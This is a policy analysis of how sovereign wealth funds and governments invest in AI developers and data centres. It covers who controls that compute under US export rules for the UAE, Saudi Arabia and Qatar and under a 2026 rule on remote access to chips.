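Profit is the best-documented benefit, although MGX won't know how much it has made until it sells. Control is much harder to buy. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and that a separate trust elects most of the board. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of the company in non-voting shares. A Gulf fund with a few per cent would probably not get more power than Amazon and Google have.

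Funds get much stronger rights when they buy data centre companies. MGX and its partners own all of Aligned, which has 51 campuses. They can decide where it builds and which customers it seeks, though they say they will let it operate independently.

So far, compute has been reserved for the developers that receive the funds' money. MGX's French joint venture with Bpifrance and Mistral now plans up to 3 GW, and Varghese reports that Mistral will get priority access. Anthropic's other shareholders include the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which joined its May round, and Anthropic expects these relationships to help it expand its compute reliably. A sovereign wealth fund can't offer scarce memory chips, so it has less to trade for special treatment.

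Humain has the clearest link between a stake in an AI company and a data centre at home, but the data centre plan came first. Humain and xAI agreed in November 2025 to develop more than 500 MW in Saudi Arabia, and Humain bought its shares in xAI's next funding round. The investment may have strengthened the partnership, but it can't have prompted it unless the two sides had already discussed investing. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that the software company Adobe is moving some of its AI work onto Humain's infrastructure. Humain therefore finances one American AI company while competing with others for cloud customers.

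### Emirati chips in New York and Minnesota

Gulf companies also own compute in the United States. Core42, G42's cloud division, owns the chips in two buildings it has leased at Lake Mariner, a campus in western New York that belongs to TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company. G42 said the site would serve American customers. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* (2026) estimates that the site has 58 MW of computing equipment, equal to about 72,000 H100s, and cost $2.2 billion.

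The first building was running by October 2025, a month before the US government approved G42's own chip purchases for the UAE. Chips that stay in the United States don't need an export licence, so Core42 could start there while G42 waited for approval. Epoch AI counts the second building as operational from the end of March 2026, but notes that a drone video in May showed its cooling fans weren't turning. In May Core42 also leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, and in June it secured $550 million in financing from HSBC, according to EnterpriseAM.

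Core42 shares the Lake Mariner site with a much larger private tenant, the neocloud Fluidstack. Fluidstack has leased more than 360 MW from TeraWulf, and Google guarantees $3.2 billion of its lease payments, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). Core42's 70 MW might otherwise have gone to Fluidstack. But Core42 signed first and helped TeraWulf, a bitcoin company, move into AI hosting, which may have made Fluidstack's deal easier.

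### Investment pledges and chip licences

The US government has linked Emirati investment to chip access several times. In a May 2025 agreement, the United States and the UAE promised major investment in chips and data centres on both sides, according to the US Department of Commerce. In October the department approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, as The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports.

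In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a group of favoured export partners. G42 and Core42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027. After that, they will need new approval unless they have become American companies. In its announcement, the bureau noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

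If "matching" means investing a dollar in America for every dollar invested in the UAE, the $30 billion first phase of Stargate UAE would require $30 billion of investment in America. Core42's site in New York would cover about 7% of that, if it counts. New data centres presumably count for more than existing OpenAI shares, because buying those shares adds nothing to American infrastructure.

Qatar's position looks similar. QIA has pledged to invest $500 billion in the United States, and the Commerce Department mentioned Qatari investment when it announced Qatar's chip deal in November 2026.

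It is less clear that holdings in AI developers influence policy. EnterpriseAM argues that they do, because AI companies support the American stock market and the Trump administration wants their investors to stay. But the UAE had other ways to win favour. It supported the United States in the Iran war, and an Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether that purchase affected the chip approvals. Any of these factors could have contributed to the July rule, so the rule is weak evidence for the influence of any one of them.

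A fund probably has the most influence over a developer that expects to need its money again. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states soft power over the company. Now that Anthropic has listed, it can sell shares to the public instead, which should weaken that influence.

### Government stakes in chipmakers

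A government that buys part of a chipmaker to secure chips may get little say in how the company is run. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already set aside for the company. Under the terms Intel announced, the government gets no board seat and generally votes with the board. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business.

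Those terms don't give American buyers or the government priority over other customers. Intel also makes few of the AI chips that are in short supply. The stake could increase supply later by keeping Intel in the foundry business, but only if Intel can make advanced chips that designers such as Nvidia want to order.

Other governments have owned chipmakers for longer. Taiwan's government holds about 6% of TSMC, which still plans its production around its customers' forecasts. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that helped found MGX, owned about 80% of the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries in 2025. This stake did not help the UAE get AI chips, because GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018.

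Governments have had more effect on who gets chips through legal powers such as export licensing than through owning stakes. A licence requirement lets a government stop a sale, while a stake can give it information and some goodwill.

### More capacity or higher prices

State money can increase the total amount of compute, or it can help one buyer outbid another for the same chips and sites. The best example of it increasing the total is Theseus, a new company that GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own. They will provide most of the equity for data centres built for Anthropic, the anchor customer, starting in the United States. Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that the sites would cause.

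The Aligned purchase is a more mixed case. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the buyers include a partnership founded by MGX, Microsoft, Nvidia and the American asset manager BlackRock, and the partnership's anchor investors include the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek. Most of the $40 billion valuation reflects campuses Aligned had already built or planned. The new money is the $5 billion the buyers have promised for expansion.

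That could still pay for a lot of building. The partnership hopes that, with borrowing, $30 billion of equity will support up to $100 billion of total investment. At the same ratio, $5 billion would support about $17 billion. If equipment costs $40 billion per gigawatt, as Nvidia prices it, and construction takes 30% of the total budget, as at Paducah, $17 billion would pay for the buildings and power systems of a 1 GW campus, but not its chips. The sellers can also reinvest what they received. They included funds managed by Macquarie, which is now helping to build Theseus.

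State money is most likely to displace other buyers in the market for chips. If a fund gives a developer $10 billion and the developer spends it all on Nvidia's newest systems, it gets about 250 MW of equipment. While Nvidia is sold out, other customers have to wait for that much equipment. The money is more likely to increase the total supply of chips if the developer uses it to reserve later deliveries, because suppliers then have time to expand.

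Any one fund has only a small effect. MGX plans to invest $10 billion a year, about 1% of what the industry now spends on data centres and chips. Anthropic raised $95 billion in two private rounds in 2026, only part of it from state funds. That would cover about 15% of its named compute contracts, which come to roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu.

Much of the money that sovereign wealth funds invested in AI developers probably replaced private money. Gulf News carried a Bloomberg report that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in November, so other buyers would almost certainly have taken the shares that MGX bought. The earlier rounds are harder to judge because Anthropic was selling much larger stakes to fewer investors.

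The terms that other investors offered would be better evidence. If those investors wanted a much lower price or would have bought only part of a round, the state funds made a real difference. Theseus will have made a difference if it opens sites with new power supply that no other developer was ready to finance. If it mainly takes over sites that already had a grid connection and a willing builder, GIC's money will have changed the owner and perhaps the tenant, but added little capacity.

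## Who controls the compute once it is built?

A state that owns a data centre, or holds shares in the company that runs it, may not control what the machines do. The host country can nearly always shut them down, because it controls the electricity supply and can send in the police. Keeping them running and up to date is harder, because that usually requires cooperation from an operator, a chip designer and the US government. In the Gulf, the US government has approved large chip sales on terms that give it a continuing say in how the buyers use the chips.

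### Four tests of control

A government can check how much control it has by asking four questions about each site. The answers often name different parties.

| Question | Who usually decides | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can switch the machines off? | The host government, the operator, and any government that can give the operator orders | Where the operator has its headquarters, and who holds the administrator accounts |
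| Who can see or refuse workloads? | The operator | Who can read the usage logs, and on what grounds the operator may turn a customer away |
| Who can give capacity to another user? | The owner or operator, within existing contracts | How much capacity tenants have reserved, and for how long |
| Who can get the next generation of chips? | The chip designer and the exporting government | How many chips the export approval covers, and when it ends |

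Any one of several parties can usually switch a site off. The host can cut the power, the operator can lock users out, and a foreign government can order an operator under its jurisdiction to lock them out. A state that wants security of supply could test how much it depends on the operator by having its own staff run the site for a week without the operator's help.

Operators can see who is paying, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but they may not be able to see what the customer is training. Customers can encrypt their data, and recent Nvidia chips can keep it encrypted during processing.

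Contracts limit an owner's power to reassign capacity. If a tenant has reserved a site for 15 years, the state that owns the building can't give that capacity to a ministry unless the contract or an emergency priority law allows it.

A site that lost access to new chips would still work, but it would gradually fall behind its competitors. Epoch AI's central estimate is that computing performance per dollar grows 49% a year, so after four years a competitor could buy about five times as much performance for the same money.

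The Oxagon campus in Saudi Arabia shows why it helps to assess control by site as well as by company. The Public Investment Fund owns 51% of Humain, and Aramco has bought the other 49% for about $2.6 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). The Saudi state therefore controls Humain, but DataVolt will own and operate the campus, and Nebius would choose the users of up to half of the first 100 MW. Unless Humain's contracts provide otherwise, it may hold few of the four powers over that half.

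### Who operates data centres outside the United States

The best data on operators come from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), in which Richardson, Yi and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They searched for projects in 193 countries with the AI search tool Perplexity, read the underlying news reports and announcements themselves, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

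| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, except in China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but their projects were more expensive and made up almost half of the total value. Projects run by domestic companies made up only 11%. The table lists Chinese companies separately even when they operate in China, and counting those as domestic raises the local share to about 15%.

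Projects accounting for more than a third of the value have no identified operator. The American share would stay at 48% if American companies ran none of these projects and rise to 84% if they ran all of them. The true share is probably nearer the low end, because the researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies, most of them American or Chinese, and so were more likely to miss small local operators than a company like Microsoft.

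The value figures are also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues used investment because few projects publish their number of chips. But a billion dollars buys more capacity where land and labour are cheap, and they found no investment figure for many projects. A hyperscaler that announces a multi-billion-dollar national programme therefore has a large effect on the results, while a public laboratory that announces a new machine without giving its cost may not count.

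The catalogue predates Stargate UAE, Humain and the EU's call for gigafactories. These projects could have changed the shares in either direction, since some have American operators and others have state-owned or European ones.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim legal authority over. They took a figure of 54% for capacity on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. The same calculation for AI data centres gives up to 80%. If American companies also ran all the projects without an identified operator, the total would reach 93%. Including the missing data on China would lower the estimate. The 54% also covers only hyperscale data centres, not all compute.

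Legal authority over a data centre does not guarantee control of it. When an American company operates a data centre abroad, the host country can claim authority because the building is on its territory, and Washington can claim authority because the operator is American. An American operator in Paris, for example, could face an order from Washington that French law forbids it to obey. Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and agreements between the governments.

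Few host countries can play American and Chinese operators off against each other. American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Only five countries, including Saudi Arabia and Kenya, had both.

Avoiding American operators would not remove American influence either. US companies had some role, such as supplying hardware or finance, in projects that made up 93% of AI value. Every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify used American-designed chips.

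### What the UAE's approval allows

The United States attaches conditions to those chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has applied many of the repealed AI Diffusion Rule's security and customer checks through deals with individual countries. The most detailed public terms are in the UAE rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule treats five groups of buyers differently.

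| Recipient in the UAE | Can it receive advanced AI chips without a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, with no end date |
| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes, with no end date |
| MGX | No, but the bureau intends to look favourably on applications |
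| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | No, unless the US government approves them |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the approved list. A ministry can therefore import chips for its own use, but it can't pass its exemption on to a contractor or a state-owned company. Such a company can ask to join the list, and the US commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Anthropic is not on the list, although MGX owns shares in it.

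G42's approval lasts 270 days, but a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before the war. A site that G42 began when the rule took effect would need chips long after the approval expired, so lenders would have to judge whether Washington will renew the approval.

According to the rule's explanatory text, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by 6 April. The binding list is stricter, because the approval expires automatically on that date unless the bureau gives notice, and the list does not mention becoming a US company. Even if G42 becomes a US company by then, it might therefore want written confirmation that its approval continues.

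Nobody outside the US government seems to know what "become U.S. companies" means. EnterpriseAM reports that export control lawyers had never seen such a clause. It could require only incorporation in an American state, or the sale of a majority stake, or a separate American board for sensitive parts of the business. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to a US company, according to Bloomberg, cited by EnterpriseAM. Washington may have included the clause to keep its options open, to gain leverage in wider talks with the UAE, or because it wants American ownership.

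If G42 became an American company, it would find it harder to sell "sovereign" computing to governments in the Middle East and Africa, because US authorities could demand data from it wherever it operates. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch". But G42's customers already depend on Washington for new chips, so they would lose only part of the independence they thought they had bought.

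If the approval lapsed, new deliveries would need a licence. The rule does not require G42 to switch off chips it has already installed, but G42 would have less freedom to pass them to other companies, because the controls also cover transfers between companies inside the UAE.

### Saudi Arabia's numerical limit

The Saudi terms are different. On 19 November 2025, Washington approved chip sales to Humain and G42 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not specify.

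The 2025 limit is measured in GB300 equivalents, so newer chips presumably use it up faster. Humain's October 2026 order includes about 6,000 Blackwell chips and 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. If officials count one Vera Rubin chip as more than about 1.4 GB300s, as they probably will because Vera Rubin is a generation newer, the order alone exceeds the limit and needs further approval. Humain has set aside 50 MW for an American customer, which may make approval easier.

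A numerical limit lets Washington set terms again whenever the buyer wants to grow. It also gives Humain more certainty than G42 has, because Humain knows how many chips it is allowed to buy, while G42 has no published ceiling but could lose its exemption in April.

### Qatar as a worked example

Qatar can buy 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 under its deal with Washington. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) says American companies own those sites, but the U.S. Department of Commerce describes them only as "operated" by American companies. A Qatari landlord could therefore own the buildings and perhaps the chips.

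The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are, and US officials will monitor compliance. The announcement does not cover who may shut a site down or reassign its capacity, so the answers below on both points are inferences from who runs each site.

| Question | QAI's chips | Chips at American-operated sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can switch them off? | QAI, any contractor that runs the site, and the Qatari state (inferred) | The American operator, Washington through that operator, and the Qatari state through the power supply (inferred) |
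| Who can see or refuse workloads? | QAI or its contractor, within the customer checks | The American operator, within the customer checks |
| Who can reassign capacity? | QAI, within its contracts and the access rules (inferred) | The American operator, within its contracts (inferred) |
| Who decides on chips after 2028? | Washington | Washington |

Suppose Qatar's health ministry suddenly needs 5,000 chips. QAI could free them by moving or compensating some of its customers, if the ministry passes the access checks. At an American-operated site, the ministry would have to negotiate, unless Qatar had reserved capacity when it granted the land and power. If Qatar had reserved 5% of the 200,000 chips, the ministry would have 10,000 available.

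If Washington objected to one of QAI's customers, it would have no American operator to instruct, but it could withhold chips that QAI had not yet received. If QAI had received 60,000 of its 100,000 chips, Washington could withhold the other 40,000. This leverage shrinks as chips are delivered and grows again when they need replacing. At an American-operated site, Washington can put pressure on the operator at any time.

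Control of QAI's chips also depends on what its contractor does. QAI is installing GPUs with MEEZA, a Qatari data centre company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). If MEEZA provides only the building and power, QAI controls who uses the chips. If MEEZA also administers the servers, QAI needs the right to take over the administrator accounts.

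American operators would run two-thirds of Qatar's chips if both groups used their full allowance. That is more than the 56% of AI value they had in the 775-project review. Both allowances are ceilings, so the split could be quite different. If American companies brought in only 50,000 chips and QAI used its full allowance, QAI would have two-thirds. The Qatari government's account, reported in Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, included no locations or timetable.

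### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, American rules have also covered what foreign data centres do with chips after delivery, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company from China or another restricted country a "significant volume" of computing power.

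The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), measured at one site or across linked sites. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of those operations in bits. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and about 759 H100s would reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 750, which it credits to TechCrunch. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold.

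Developers commonly train models with 16-bit operations, and an H100 can perform only about half as many of these a second as 8-bit operations. At 40% of that lower peak, 759 H100s would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. A restricted company that stayed below the threshold could still run a service or adapt an existing model, but it could hardly train a frontier model from scratch. Renting 700 chips at each of ten separate data centres would help it serve more users, but large training runs need the chips to work closely together, and connecting the sites would make them "linked" under the rule.

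Operators and their suppliers now need to check several things, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains:

- whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies;
- whether a customer from elsewhere is training models for a restricted company or supplying models to it;
- how much computing power each customer group gets across linked sites;
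- whether any of this changes after the chips arrive.

According to Holland & Knight, the rule presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't provide this information. The supplier must therefore stop the sale until it has resolved the doubt. Katten advises operators to include rights to audit, suspend and terminate customers in their contracts. These rights may give an operator more power over workloads, even at a site that a foreign government owns.

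The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing power to a restricted company, its owner or operator needs American authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. G42's exemption doesn't remove this requirement, because the UAE rule leaves such end-use restrictions in force.

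The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. Katten warns that it seems to conflict with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

A second restriction may apply to smaller sites. The bureau says its older controls apply if a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, a data centre with 600 H100s, 400 of them rented to a Chinese company, could need a licence even though it is below the new threshold. The bureau says this restriction has applied since 2023, which National Law Review says may surprise many companies.

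The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A court could therefore decide that the rule exceeds the bureau's authority. In the meantime, most operators will probably comply because they need more American chips.

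This fear of losing future chip supplies can also make non-American operators comply with the rule. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies ran about half of foreign data centres by value, which left Washington with little influence over the other half except through chip sales. The November rule uses those sales to govern what happens after the chips are sold. A state that hires a local operator for its data centre avoids orders addressed to American companies, but if it uses American chips, it still has to check its customers on Washington's behalf.

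### Oversight and concentration of power

Some researchers see a benefit in having so few companies run so much compute. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which an operator can hardly overlook. Richardson and colleagues build on earlier proposals for operators to keep records, verify AI companies' promises and enforce regulation. They think American operators may be the US government's second most far-reaching tool for influencing AI abroad, after export controls. An export ban affects only future deliveries, whereas an operator can suspend a customer's account within minutes.

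A regulator also needs fewer agreements when there are few operators. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five reported every very large training run, a regulator would have oversight of most of the compute that could be used for one. With hundreds of independent operators, a developer turned away by one could look for another with laxer rules.

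Critics of concentration may still object to these particular companies holding the power. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta develop their own models, and three of them rent compute to other developers. A company that keeps detailed records on its customers learns when a competitor is preparing a large training run. A duty to refuse dangerous workloads would also give it an excuse to refuse workloads that go against its own interests. A regulator could reduce this risk by having an independent body review refusals, but that would lose some of the speed that makes operators useful.

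The other concern is that all five companies are subject to one government. When the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, customers abroad had no vote in the decision and no obvious way to appeal. Similar orders to the hyperscalers would affect far more people. A government could use this power to stop a dangerous training run, but also to win a trade dispute or cut off a political opponent.

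So far the United States has used the power mainly to decide who gets compute, not to make models safer. The November rule is meant to keep companies in China and other restricted countries from training models that could support weapons programmes or cyberattacks. It checks who the customers are and whom they work for. An American developer can rent 100,000 chips in Norway and train any model it likes without triggering the rule. A government that wanted to regulate model safety could use the same records.

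Concentrated ownership doesn't guarantee complete oversight either. In about four months, JUPITER, the German public supercomputer, could complete a training run larger than those needed for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a regulator that watched only the five largest owners would miss it. As developers learn to train good models with less compute, oversight will need to cover more sites.

State-backed programmes affect this balance only if they bring in an operator that Washington can't instruct. A government that pays for a data centre and hires Microsoft to run it has added an owner but not an independent decision-maker. An independent operator gives users an alternative, but also gives regulators another company to watch. Oversight need not become much harder if one regulator covers many operators. All seven of the EU's planned gigafactories, for example, would be under EU law.

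American policy on this is inconsistent. Richardson and colleagues suggest that Washington encourage its companies to keep running data centres in strategic locations. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. If the threat worked, local companies would probably run more of the new sites, and the US government would lose influence over those sites. Washington would then depend more on chip sales, which give it leverage only while buyers have no good alternative.

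The host government and the United States could share the power to stop a data centre. If both had to agree, neither could cut users off arbitrarily on its own, but either could protect a dangerous project by refusing. Allowing each to act alone would let them stop a dangerous project quickly, but users could then face arbitrary orders from either government. An agreement could combine the two rules by letting either government pause a training run above a set size, while requiring both to agree before an operator cuts off a hospital's computing.
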